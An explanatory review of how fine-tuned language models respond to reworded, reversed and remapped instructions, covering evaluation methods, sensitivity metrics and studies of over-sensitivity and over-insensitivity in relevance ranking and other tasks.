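# How fine-tuned language models respond to reworded and reversed instructions

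## Instructions, fine-tuning and prompt templates

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. People direct the resulting model with instructions in ordinary language, such as "Translate this sentence" or "Sort this complaint into a category." A fine-tuned model's answers may depend on the instruction's meaning or mostly on patterns the model learned in training. Researchers find out which by editing the instruction and checking whether the answer changes when it should.

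A search engine can use a language model to label each passage it retrieves for a query "Relevant" or "Irrelevant". Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, trained models for this task on 10,000 pairs of query and passage, using the same instruction for every pair within a training run. In the shortest version of the instruction, the model was told that it was a passage relevance judge and that it should decide whether the passage answered the query and reply with exactly one of the two words.

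When an instruction is reworded after training, the amount of text changed is a poor guide to whether the correct answers change. One of Choi's test instructions reads "Does the passage answer the query?" and then names the two labels. It drops more than half of the training instruction's words but calls for the same judgment, so every passage should keep its label. Another test instruction is longer and defines the labels, with "Relevant" for a passage that answers the query and "Irrelevant" for one that does not. Swapping the two labels in that instruction, which Choi's experiments do not do, would move only two words but reverse every correct answer.

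### The parts of a prompt

The prompt is the whole text that the model receives. The term was once used more narrowly. Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues note in *The Prompt Report* (2024) that the 2020 GPT-3 paper used "prompt" only for the word to be translated and called the rest a task description. When testing instructions, it helps to divide the prompt into four parts.

The instruction describes the task, and the input is the material to work on, here a query and a passage. The survey *Large Language Model Instruction Following* (2023) treats the two as separate arguments, *y* = θ(*I*, *x*), where θ is the model, *I* the instruction, *x* the input and *y* the output. The permitted outputs are the valid answers, in this case two words. The layout is how these parts are arranged, including their order, line breaks and punctuation. Many prompts also contain worked examples, a role for the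 model to play or background information.

A template is the fixed text and layout that surround each new input. Schulhoff and colleagues give the example "Classify the tweet as positive or negative: {TWEET}", where the braces mark the slot for the input. Templates can have several slots. Some of those collected in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (Sun, Shaib and Wallace, 2023) have slots for the text, the question and the list of options.

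Chat software also wraps each message in special markers that show whether it comes from the system's operator, the user or the assistant, then adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). A model can react to a change of layout as well as to a change of words, so it matters that Choi kept each model's own chat format throughout and varied only the instruction.

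Permitted outputs should be considered separately because other software often depends on them. *From Prompts to Templates* (2025), an analysis of prompt templates in real applications, found that JSON, a structured data format, was the most common output format after plain text, and noted that predictable output prevents errors in later processing. Each permitted output also needs a meaning. Schulhoff and colleagues use the term verbalizer for the rule that ties an output such as "+" to a label such as "positive". Swapping the labels in the relevance task changes this rule but not the list of permitted words.

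| Part | In the relevance task | After a rewording | After the label swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Decide whether the passage answers the query | Different words, same request | Each label now has the other's meaning |
| Input | Query and passage | Same | Same |
| Permitted outputs | "Relevant", "Irrelevant" | Same | Same |
| Layout | Order, line breaks, chat markers | Same | Same |
| Correct answer for a passage that answers the query | "Relevant" | "Relevant" | "Irrelevant" |

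### What supervised fine-tuning does

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model computes the probability of each token in an answer given the prompt and the tokens before it, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the answer. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the reference answers paired with a set of prompts more probable.

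Training reduces a loss called the negative log-likelihood, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the reference answer. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5, and 4.6 for 0.01, so confident mistakes produce a much larger loss than hesitation. The losses of an answer's tokens add up. If "Irrelevant" consists of two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.95, its loss is 0.22 plus 0.05, or 0.27.

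Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, define the usual loss, which in simplified notation is

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{examples}}\;\sum_{t}\log P(a_t \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

where *q* is an example's prompt, *a*ₜ the *t*-th token of its reference answer and *N* the number of answer tokens in all the examples together. The prompt appears only behind the vertical bar, as something given. The model receives no credit for predicting the instruction or the passage; the loss counts answer tokens alone. Lambert gives the usual reason for this masking, which is that the model should learn to write responses and has no need to learn to write users' questions.

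Even with masking, the instruction feeds into the computation of every answer token, and training can strengthen or weaken its influence. But the model learns to use the instruction only by learning to predict the answers, and an instruction that is identical in all 10,000 examples gives no information about how one answer differs from another.

The fine-tuning loss conventionally gives prompt tokens a weight of zero and answer tokens a weight of one, which may not be the best choice. Chatterjee and colleagues trained 525 models with different weights, covering five base models and three datasets. The conventional setting did not have the highest average score over five benchmarks in any of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. The best setting scored about 6.6 percent higher in relative terms. That figure somewhat overstates the advantage, because the best setting was picked from 35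 by benchmark score and compared with a single fixed one.

Negative log-likelihood also serves as a score on examples the model has not seen. It measures how much probability the model gave to the answers that actually occurred, so it is useful when no single answer is right, as in predicting what a person will choose. The score can fall even when the model gets no more answers right. For example, raising the probability of the correct label from 0.6 to 0.9 on every passage lowers the score from 0.51 to 0.11 without changing any predicted label. A low score also does not show which part of the prompt the model relied on.

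Many developers leave most of the model unchanged during fine-tuning. In low-rank adaptation, the method of *LoRA* (2021), the original weight matrices stay frozen. Training adjusts only an adapter beside each one, a pair of thin matrices whose product acts as a correction. At rank 8, the size Choi used, a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix needs about 65,000 trainable values instead of 16.8 million. Training fewer values sometimes reduces accuracy. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites experiments on the 7-billion-parameter model Llama 2 in which adapters of rank 16 and 64 performed worse than full fine-tuning.

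Reinforcement learning works without reference answers. The model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable, often with a penalty for differing too much from the starting model. The score may come from a second model trained on human preferences or, in areas such as mathematics, from an automatic check of the result.

### Instruction tuning and task-specific fine-tuning

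Two practices use this method with different data. One of these, instruction tuning, trains a model on many tasks, each stated in words, so that it will follow instructions it has not seen before. Lambert gives the example of the question "What is the capital of France?" A model that has only been pretrained may continue with more questions about capitals, while an instruction-tuned model answers that it is Paris. Sun and colleagues describe one collection of instruction-tuning data, Super-NaturalInstructions, that covers more than 1,600 tasks.

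Task-specific fine-tuning trains a model on examples of one task or a narrow family of tasks, often with a single instruction. Developers use it to make the model accurate on that task. They may hope the model can still follow other instructions, but they do not train it to do so. The relevance models were fine-tuned this way.

A paper's terminology doesn't reliably show which practice it is about. Lambert uses "supervised fine-tuning" as another term for instruction tuning, whereas Choi applies it to training on relevance labels alone. Many models have also had both kinds of training. Choi trained publicly released instruction-tuned models to label relevance, so the models had already learned to follow varied instructions. If one of them then ignored a label swap, the narrow training might have caused the failure, or the model might have had the same fault beforehand. Only testing the same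 model before and after the narrow training would show which.

The starting point cannot be taken for granted. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) observes that studies of instruction tuning mainly test whether a model can perform new tasks, and seldom whether it can set aside a familiar task when instructed to. The label swap requires the second ability, because the passages look just like those for which the model has always written "Relevant", but the instruction now calls for the other word.

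### Reading off an answer

An evaluator has two usual ways to find out which label a model gives. In free generation the model writes text, and a program searches that text for a label. In one of his experiments, on product search, Choi let the model write up to six tokens, always taking the most probable next token, and checked whether the output began with one of the two labels. In likelihood scoring the model writes nothing. The evaluator computes the probability of each permitted label as a continuation of the prompt and takes the higher one. For ranking passages Choi used the difference

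*s* = log *P*("Relevant") − log *P*("Irrelevant"),

both conditional on the prompt, which gives a graded score by which to sort the passages as well as a label.

Free generation resembles ordinary use and lets the model write out its reasoning before answering, but a rigid rule for finding the answer in the output can mark a good answer wrong because of its format. Likelihood scoring always returns a permitted label, even when the model would not have written one. Suppose the model gives "Relevant" a probability of 0.03 and "Irrelevant" 0.01, with the remaining 0.96 on other text, such as a request for clarification. The method records "Relevant", even though the model would probably have written something else.

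Likelihood scoring also tends to favor short options over long ones, because every extra token multiplies in another probability below one. The evaluation in *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a multiple-choice mathematics test, corrects for this by dividing each option's log-likelihood by its number of tokens. For closed commercial models, whose probabilities outsiders cannot read, it had to use generated text instead. Likelihood scoring can, however, take less computation than generation. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) explains that it needs one pass through the model per candidate answer, while generation needs one per token written.

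The choice between free generation and likelihood scoring can change a conclusion about instructions. Choi gave an 8-billion-parameter model ten wordings of the product-search instruction and measured the standard deviation of its accuracy across them. Under free generation, the standard deviation rose after fine-tuning from 0.012 to 0.014 or 0.017, depending on the training instruction. Under likelihood scoring, it fell from 0.014 to 0.012 with one training instruction and hardly changed with the other. Average accuracy was nearly the same by both methods, and over 99 percent of the generated answers were valid labels, so formatting failures do not explain the gap. These differences of half a percentage point or less are too small to show that fine-tuning made the model more or less consistent across wordings, but they do show that figures from the two methods should not be compared directly.

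### Where users change the instructions

Developers also use fine-tuned models for jobs other than search ranking. Some models grade the answers of competing models, replacing human raters at lower cost. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* concerns models that classify prompts as safe or unsafe, which can act as content filters. Psychologists have fine-tuned models on records of past experiments, hoping to use them as simulated participants.

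In all of these jobs, users keep editing the model's instructions after training. A moderation team amends its policy to allow a category of post it used to remove. Someone running a grading model decides that brevity should count in an answer's favour, and a psychologist asks how participants would act if a game's rules were reversed. A model can fail these users by changing its answers when they have only tidied the wording, or by giving the old answers when the request has changed. The second failure is harder to notice because the output still looks right. The moderation filter, for example, still returns valid labels, but they follow the old policy.

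## Two opposite errors: reacting to wording and ignoring meaning

An evaluator has to know whether the correct answer changed to judge whether the model's answer should have changed. Let *g*(*I*, *x*) be the correct answer to input *x* under instruction *I*, and *f*(*I*, *x*) the model's answer. The evaluator replaces *I* with an edited instruction *I*′, keeps *x* the same, and compares the answers before and after.

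The edit is a rewording if the correct answer stays the same for every possible input, so that *g*(*I*′, *x*) = *g*(*I*, *x*). A reversal turns the instruction into its opposite, and a remapping changes what labels, symbols or actions stand for. Both change the correct answer for some or all inputs, and the evaluator can identify those inputs in advance. Reversing a five-point rating scale turns a 2 into a 4 but leaves a 3 unchanged, so a model that correctly answered 3 before should still answer 3.

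The two errors are then

$$\text{over-sensitivity:}\quad f(I',x)\neq f(I,x)\ \text{ although }\ g(I',x)=g(I,x)$$

$$\text{over-insensitivity:}\quad f(I',x)=f(I,x)\ \text{ although }\ g(I',x)\neq g(I,x)$$

*Rephrase Before You Act* (2026) reports an extreme case of over-sensitivity to wording in a robot controller. The controller succeeded in every trial with the instruction "fire up the stove" but in only 6 percent of trials with "turn on the stove". A moderation filter that still follows last month's policy after the policy has changed makes the opposite error, over-insensitivity to meaning.

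The stability rate is the share of items on which the answer stays the same after a rewording. The flip rate is the share on which the answer changes as it should after a reversal. Both rates compare the model's answers with each other, so they do not show whether the original answers were right. This matters most when there are only two labels. A model that wrongly calls a passage "Relevant", and still does so after a reversal, is now correct. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, avoid the problem by defining both errors only for items that the model got right before the edit.

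For most instructions, no formula gives *g*, so people have to supply it. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call the source of correct answers a labelling oracle. In their work on images, they used a panel of people in place of the oracle and counted an edited image as having a new label only if more than 70 percent of the panel agreed on one.

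### What each edit calls for

Researchers also remove instructions, scramble them or replace them with unrelated text. The examples below use a yes-or-no version of the relevance task, whose original instruction is "Does the passage answer the query? Reply yes or no."

| Edit | Example | Correct answer | Response called for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Say yes if the passage answers the query, otherwise no." | Unchanged | Same answer |
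| Removal | Query and passage alone | Not settled | No answer is plainly correct |
| Irrelevant text | A sentence about cooking replaces the instruction | Not settled | No answer is plainly correct |
| Scrambling | The same words in random order | Unchanged if a reader can still recover the request, otherwise not settled | Same answer if the request is recoverable |
| Reversal | "Does the passage fail to answer the query? Reply yes or no." | Opposite | Opposite answer |
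| Remapping | "Reply 1 for yes and 2 for no." | Same judgment, new symbol | The new symbol |

Swapping the labels "Relevant" and "Irrelevant" is a remapping that has the effect of a reversal.

A model that gives the same answer after words are removed from its input is not necessarily too insensitive to meaning. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) describes a procedure that deletes the least important words of an input one by one while the model's prediction stays the same. People became less accurate when they saw only the shortened inputs. But Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) point out in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* that it is unclear what a model should do with text that no one would write. Niu and Bansal (2018) take the stricter view in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models* that even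 when a changed request leaves nothing sensible to do, the reply should differ from the old one, for instance by declining to help.

Their standard is reasonable for a model that can write anything, but a classifier restricted to "yes" and "no" cannot decline to answer. Tramèr and colleagues allow for this by giving their oracle an extra category for inputs with no proper label. Removed instructions and irrelevant text belong in that category, so they should not count towards the stability rate or the flip rate. They can still show how much a model's answers depend on having the instruction.

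### Four models on 100 items

Suppose an evaluator gives four models 100 items, each with two possible labels, then repeats the test once with a reworded instruction and once with a reversed one. The numbers are invented.

| Model | Answers kept after rewording | Answers flipped after reversal | Stability rate + flip rate − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the instruction | 95 | 90 | 0.85 |
| Ignores the instruction | 99 | 3 | 0.02 |
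| Brittle | 60 | 55 | 0.15 |
| Tosses a coin | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The last column is the share of answers that change after the reversal minus the share that change after the rewording. The model that reads its instruction scores 0.85 (0.90 minus 0.05). A model that changes its answers equally often in both cases scores zero, whether it always changes them or never does. The brittle model scores 0.15 because it changes 55% of its answers after the reversal, when it should, and 40% after the rewording, when it should not.

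This index is only an illustration. It weights both errors equally, although one may harm a user far more than the other. It also doesn't measure accuracy, so a model that answered every item wrongly under every instruction could score a perfect 1. Nor does the score show which error lowered it, since a model that kept 99 answers and flipped 16 would score 0.15, the same as the brittle model.

On the rewording test alone, the model that ignores its instruction ranks first. It keeps 99 answers, while the model that reads its instruction keeps 95. Niu and Bansal found a real system of this kind, a dialogue model called DynoNet that works with a partner to find an entry their two databases share. It was unaffected by the edits that had disrupted the other dialogue models they tested. After further tests, they concluded that it responded only to the names and other entities in its partner's messages.

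Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, found a similar pattern in models that answer questions about chest X-rays. They reworded yes-or-no questions and, separately, replaced the X-rays with blank images. Google's MedGemma-27B was the steadiest of three models, changing its answer after at least one rewording on 9.4 percent of questions, but it also gave the same answer without the X-ray on 85 percent of them. The smaller MedGemma-4B changed its answer on 18.2 percent of questions and gave the same answer without the X-ray on 66.4 percent. Their "flip rate" counts these unwanted changes, not the wanted ones that follow a reversal. Three models are too few to establish a general trade-off between steadiness and reliance on the image, and CheXagent, the least steady, relied on the image slightly less than MedGemma-4B by this measure. MedGemma-27B seems to have neglected the input rather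 than the instruction, but a model can do well on a rewording test by neglecting either one.

The standard deviation across wordings, which Choi used, has the same limitation, since it would be zero for a model that ignored the wording entirely. It can also miss over-sensitivity, because a model may be equally accurate under two wordings while getting different passages wrong.

Accuracy after a change of content is also hard to interpret because a model that barely reacts to the change can look as if the new wording confused it. Suppose the model that ignores its instruction had 95 of the 100 items right at first. If it flips only three answers after the reversal, its accuracy falls to between 2 and 8 percent, far below the coin-tosser's 50. With two labels, a score so far below chance at least hints that the model ignored the change. With many possible answers, a confused model and one that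 ignores the change can both score near zero. In a puzzle experiment from *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025), success fell almost to zero because the narrowly fine-tuned models kept using the action words they had learned in training.

### Hard cases

Some edits look like rewordings but tighten the criterion. Changing "Does the passage answer the query?" to "Does the passage fully answer the query?" keeps most correct answers the same but changes them for passages that only partly answer the query. Since *g* has to stay the same for every input, this edit is not a rewording, and a model is right to switch to "no" for those passages. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested how well models handle such additions, using pairs such as "Is Mark Wright a photographer?" and "Is Mark Wright an accredited photographer?" A RoBERTa model fine-tuned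 to detect duplicate questions failed on 78 percent of these pairs.

Sadanandan and Behzadan screened for this problem by keeping a paraphrase only if it would have the same answer as the original for every possible X-ray. A language model judged this and rejected 93.3 percent of the paraphrases that used negation. A second model agreed with it on 458 of 500 pairs. That agreement is good, but the two still disagreed on about one pair in twelve, which matters when the models under test change only a few percent of their answers.

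A reversed instruction can also look like a mistake. After thousands of ordinary requests, a sensible assistant that receives "Reply no if the passage answers the query" might conclude that the writer had mixed up the labels and answer as before. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that the model ignored the instruction. The evaluator can show the instruction to several people and discard it if they disagree about what it means, but it is simpler to make the reversal plainly deliberate, for example by stating that the labels have the opposite of their usual meanings.

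Finally, a model may respond to the change but be unable to do the new task. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to multiply numbers by 9/5 and add 32, the familiar conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. For 328 it correctly gave 622.4. When the instruction was to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6, but the correct answer was 490.2. This is not over-insensitivity, because the answer changed, but it does not count towards the flip rate either, because the new answer was wrong.

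Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, distinguish a lack of competence from a lack of compliance. In the arithmetic example, the wrong number suggests a lack of competence. A task with only two labels has no third answer that could reveal this. A model that cannot do the reversed task may produce the old label on some items and the new one on others, much like the coin-tosser.

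### Earlier work on the two errors

Researchers studied both errors, mostly by editing inputs, for years before instruction tuning became common. Names for ignoring meaning include over-insensitivity, over-stability, undersensitivity and excessive invariance. Chen and colleagues call it obstinacy, and they call the opposite error, reacting to wording, fickleness.

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested models that answer questions about a paragraph. To the end of each paragraph, they added a sentence that resembled the question but did not affect the correct answer. Across sixteen models, the average F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75 to 36 percent. Jia and Liang attributed the drop to over-stability, because the models could not tell a sentence that answers a question from one that merely shares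 words with it. Yet the result fits the definition of over-sensitivity above, since the models' answers changed while the correct answer stayed the same.

Both descriptions are defensible. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) show that one misclassified image can be an example of either error, depending on which original image it is compared with. Naming the error therefore requires a fixed point of comparison. For instructions, this is the model's answer to the same input under the original instruction. Jacobsen and colleagues also constructed images with quite different content for which a classifier gave exactly the same probabilities over all 1,000 of its categories, which shows how severe excessive invariance can be.

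Niu and Bansal tested dialogue models for both errors, using edits that should not change the reply and edits that should. One edit of the second kind negated the main verb, for example changing "I want some coffee" to "I don't want some coffee". They measured how closely the technical verbs in a technical-support model's replies matched those in the original human replies. If the model had taken account of the negation, the match should have been weaker, but its score rose from 5.94 on ordinary messages to 6.06 on negated ones.

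Welbl and colleagues searched for altered reading comprehension questions that should have made a model abandon its answer but didn't. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model, on a question-answering dataset. Asked for the new name of Fort Caroline, it correctly answered "San Mateo" with a probability of 98 percent. When they replaced the fort with Robert Oppenheimer, it gave the same answer with 99 percent. By swapping words for others of the same grammatical type, they found at least one such question for up to 95 percent of items. That figure exaggerates the problem, because it comes from a search for the worst case and only 51 of the 100 successful alterations they inspected were well-formed questions that called for a different response. When they swapped names instead, 84 percent of the alterations were valid, and the search still succeeded on more than half of the items.

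Ribeiro and colleagues turned the two-sided idea into a general testing method called CheckList. They borrowed it from metamorphic testing, in which software engineers check how a program's outputs relate to each other without knowing the correct output for each input. An invariance test makes an edit that should not change the prediction, such as replacing one place name with another in a tweet about an airline. Google's commercial sentiment model failed this test in 20.8 percent of cases. A directional expectation test makes an edit that should change the prediction in a particular direction. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) applies the same approach to models that learn a task from examples in the prompt.

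Some directional tests do not detect over-insensitivity. In one CheckList test, the evaluator adds "You are lame." to a tweet, and the model fails if its output becomes clearly more positive, so a model that ignored the added sentence would pass. A stricter version specifies the new label. For example, changing a person's name in only one of two duplicate questions should make them non-duplicates. Two fine-tuned models failed this test on 35.1 and 30.1 percent of cases.

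Contrast sets test whether a model gives the correct label after a small edit to an item. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts make such edits to test items from ten datasets, usually changing the correct label. One edit changed the question of whether uniforms should be "worn" at school to whether they should be "banned", so an argument against became an argument for. A model is consistent on a set only if it gets every item right. If it overlooks an edit that changes the label, it must get either the original or the edited item wrong. Accuracy fell by up to 25 percent on the edited items. Gardner and colleagues caution that contrast sets can expose a failure but cannot prove that a model has mastered the task, because no one can write every possible edit.

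Reducing one error can make the other worse. Tramèr and colleagues explain this in terms of an edit's size, meaning the distance between the original and the edited version. Suppose developers train a model to keep its answer under all edits up to a certain size. If the limit is low, larger harmless edits can still change the model's answer. If it is high, it also covers small edits that change the correct answer, and the model will wrongly keep its original one. No limit prevents both errors when some harmless edits are larger than some that change the correct answer, as with the rewordings and the label swap in the relevance task.

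Tramèr and colleagues tested a digit classifier that was mathematically proven to keep the correct label on 87 percent of test images under any edit up to a set size. They edited images by hand, within that limit, so that human judges saw a different digit. The classifier agreed with the judges on only 12 percent of these images.

Chen and colleagues found the same trade-off in text. They trained BERT to judge whether one sentence followed from another, and to keep its answer when synonyms replaced words. Synonym attacks then succeeded on 11 percent of items, down from 36 percent. But when an antonym replaced a word, the model wrongly kept its answer on 63 percent of items, up from 56 percent. Accuracy on unedited examples fell only from 84.0 to 83.8 percent, so an ordinary test would have shown neither change.

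Webson and Pavlick found that instruction tuning made models more accurate and less variable across prompts. However, they judged the tuned models "too robust" in some respects, because the meaning of the prompt affected them less than it affected comparable models without instruction tuning.

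## Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning

Webson and Pavlick found that instruction tuning made models vary less across prompts. In later experiments, fine-tuning sometimes made models more sensitive to wording and sometimes less, depending on the model, the kind of edit and how the evaluator scored the answers.

Sun and colleagues tested whether instruction-tuned models do as well with new phrasings as with phrasings from their training data. They had 36 graduate students in natural language processing write 319 instructions for 75 tasks. Of these, 57 tasks came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge, and 18 from BIG-bench Lite, a more varied collection. They gave five models the new instructions and, for comparison, instructions of the same general type as those seen in training. The new instructions lowered overall accuracy by 2.2 to 5.6 percentage points,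 depending on the model. On MMLU, four of the five models lost less than one point or gained slightly. The largest loss was Alpaca-7B's on sorting texts into several categories, where its accuracy fell from 32.1 to 16.4 percent. Accuracy also varied more from one instruction to another. For Flan-T5-11B on BIG-bench questions, the standard deviation rose from 1.8 to 8.5 points. In the Flan-T5 family, which ranged from 80 million to 11 billion parameters, the accuracy gap between new and familiar instructions was no smaller for larger models.

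Unfamiliar wording may not explain the whole drop in performance, because the new instructions may have been less clear than the old ones. Giving both sets to a model that had seen neither would have tested this. But clarity doesn't easily explain why, on seven BIG-bench datasets in the same study, Flan-T5-11B did better on average with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with an unfamiliar instruction for the right one. The wrong instruction called for the same answer format as the right one, so the model may have benefited more from a familiar format than from familiar words.

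Ni, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness to Instructions of Large Language Models*, objected that earlier comparisons of seen and unseen tasks had used different inputs for the two. They gave six models the same sentences in two forms, each with four phrasings. The multiple-choice form was familiar from training, but the other, which asked the model to classify the relationship between two named entities, was not. On one dataset, Flan-T5-11B's average F1 score fell from 66.8 to 49.8 in the unfamiliar form, and the standard deviation across phrasings rose from 1.3 to 3.8. Three chat-style models showed no consistent pattern, and their scores were so low that their variation means little.

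*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews two other early projects that greatly widened the range of prompts. FormatSpread, by Sclar and colleagues, varies only separators, letter case and spacing, and reports the gap between the best and worst formats. Mizrahi and colleagues focused on paraphrases, using over 6.5 million test instances, 20 models and 39 tasks, and found that changing the paraphrase could change which model ranked higher. The review also cites a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat. These gaps grow as an evaluator tries more prompts, so they are not comparable between studies that tried different numbers of prompts.

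### Instruction-tuned models and their base versions

Because accuracy can hide changes in a model's answers, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, proposed an index that needs no correct answers. It starts from a set of *N* prompts with the same intent, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ. The model writes a response *y*ⱼ to each prompt *x*ⱼ, and the index measures how much the probability of that response changes when another prompt from the set replaces the original:

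$$\psi = \operatorname*{mean}_{i\neq j}\;\frac{\bigl|\log P(y_j\mid x_j)-\log P(y_j\mid x_i)\bigr|}{L_j}$$

Here *L*ⱼ is the number of tokens in the response. Suppose a two-token response has a probability of 0.5 under its own prompt and 0.125 under a reworded one. Their natural logarithms differ by 1.39, and dividing by two tokens gives 0.69. The index ψ is the average of such values over all ordered pairs of different prompts, and POSIX is the average of ψ over a dataset. A model whose probabilities did not change with the wording would score zero.

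Chatterjee and colleagues compared four base models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU and on Alpaca, a set of open-ended requests. Each prompt had 20 paraphrases and 20 variants with a different template.

| Model | Paraphrase, MMLU | Paraphrase, Alpaca | Template, MMLU | Template, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.160 → 0.135 | 0.252 → 0.660 | 1.120 → 0.809 | 0.202 → 0.164 |
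| Llama 3 8B | 0.110 → 0.134 | 0.249 → 0.413 | 1.106 → 1.048 | 0.150 → 0.150 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.108 → 0.126 | 0.242 → 0.296 | 1.222 → 1.464 | 0.217 → 0.124 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.189 → 0.831 | 0.281 → 0.633 | 1.672 → 1.499 | 0.369 → 0.192 |

*POSIX for the base model, then for its instruction-tuned version. Higher values mean greater sensitivity.*

The tuned version was more sensitive to paraphrasing in seven of the eight comparisons. But tuning lowered sensitivity to template changes in six comparisons, left it unchanged in one and raised it in one. The effect of instruction tuning on sensitivity therefore depends on whether the evaluator paraphrases the instruction or changes the template.

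The rise under paraphrasing may not come from learning to follow instructions, because developers had also trained the tuned versions on human preferences. To separate the two effects, Chatterjee and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 and Mistral base models only on FLAN, a large collection of tasks with instruction templates. Under paraphrasing on Alpaca, the FLAN version of Llama 2 scored 0.267, close to the base model's 0.252 and far below the chat version's 0.660. On MMLU templates, it scored 0.229, compared with 1.120 for the base model. They suggest that FLAN's many multiple-choice questions and templates caused the lower MMLU score, which would mean that tuning reduces sensitivity mainly to the kinds of variation in the training data.

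A high value also does not mean that the model misread a prompt, because a model can score high by strongly preferring different wordings of the same answer after each prompt. The MMLU paraphrases reworded the question, which is the input rather than the instruction. The Alpaca results are closer to a test of instructions, because the request makes up most of the prompt.

Adding one worked example to the prompt reduced sensitivity in most cases. On MMLU, the Mistral base model's sensitivity to template changes fell from 1.222 to 0.200, but the instruction-tuned version's fell only from 1.464 to 1.387. Second and third examples reduced sensitivity little further.

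### Task-specific fine-tuning under one instruction

Choi measured the same models before and after narrow training, which removes the differences between model families that complicate most comparisons. He defined instruction sensitivity, *S*, as the standard deviation of a model's scores across ten paraphrased instructions:

$$S(\theta)=\operatorname{Std}_{k=1,\dots,10}\;M(\theta, I_k)$$

where *M*(θ, *I*ₖ) is the score of model θ under instruction *I*ₖ. The score was nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a model orders the ten passages it ranks highest, with the most weight on the top positions. None of the ten test instructions was identical to a training instruction, and Choi screened them by hand to make sure that they all asked for the same relevance judgment.

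He trained each model separately under two instructions. The short one asked only whether the passage answered the query. The detailed one also defined a passage as relevant only if it answered the query "directly and substantially". The training labels were the same for both. Each value for a trained model in the table is an average over three training runs.

| Model | *S* before training | *S* after, short instruction | *S* after, detailed instruction |
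|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0086 | 0.0059 | 0.0083 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.0174 | 0.0165 | 0.0155 |

Before the narrow training, the larger Qwen3 models were much steadier than the smaller ones. The training cut *S* by 67 to 71 percent at 1.7 billion parameters and by 54 to 57 percent at 4 billion. Choi resampled the test queries 10,000 times, and all four 95 percent confidence intervals for the change in *S* were below zero.

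At 8 billion parameters, the effect depended on the training instruction. *S* fell by 31 percent with the short instruction and rose by 50 percent with the detailed one. Neither change alone was statistically distinguishable from zero, but the difference between them was (0.0103, with an interval from 0.0021 to 0.0173). This difference had the same sign in all three pairs of training runs. The change with a third instruction, intermediate in detail, differed from the change with the short one by almost the same amount.

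The evidence from other model families was weaker. Gemma's difference was in the same direction in every run, but it was only 0.0024 and its interval included zero. Mistral's difference was −0.0009, also indistinguishable from zero. The intervals reflect only uncertainty about the queries, so they do not show how the results would change with ten other paraphrases or many more training runs. The 8-billion-parameter result is therefore best taken as evidence that the training instruction can matter, but it does not establish a general rule about which kind is better.

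Before training, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.20 with the shortest test instruction and 0.48 with the best one. After training under the short instruction, it scored 0.48 and 0.54, respectively. *S* fell mainly because scores rose most under the worst wordings. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained under the detailed instruction, the score for the shortest test instruction fell from 0.702 to 0.690 while most others rose. That drop is smaller than the variation between training runs, but the low score under this wording contributed much of the increase in *S*.

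The large reductions at the two smaller sizes fit two different explanations. The models may have become better at recognising the same request in different words, or they may have learned to rank passages by relevance regardless of the instruction. Either could produce good results on all ten test instructions, because each asked for the judgment that the models had been trained to make. The remaining variation does not show which explanation is right, since a model's scores can change with the wording of an instruction even if the model does not use its meaning. Choi's conclusion that training often improved robustness to paraphrases is sound, but his experiments cannot show that training improved the models' reading of instructions.

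*VWEN* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a Vietnamese model of the same name with 0.8 billion parameters. It was trained on seven closely related tasks, including light and heavy paraphrasing, simplification and deciding whether two sentences mean the same. Nguyen also trained versions on paraphrasing alone and tested every version with an instruction phrasing that had not appeared in training. He reports that the new phrasing lowered scores by 0 to 0.06 on measures that run from 0 to 1, although one comparison model's score fell by 0.08. VWEN's success rate on light paraphrasing fell from 0.73 to 0.67.

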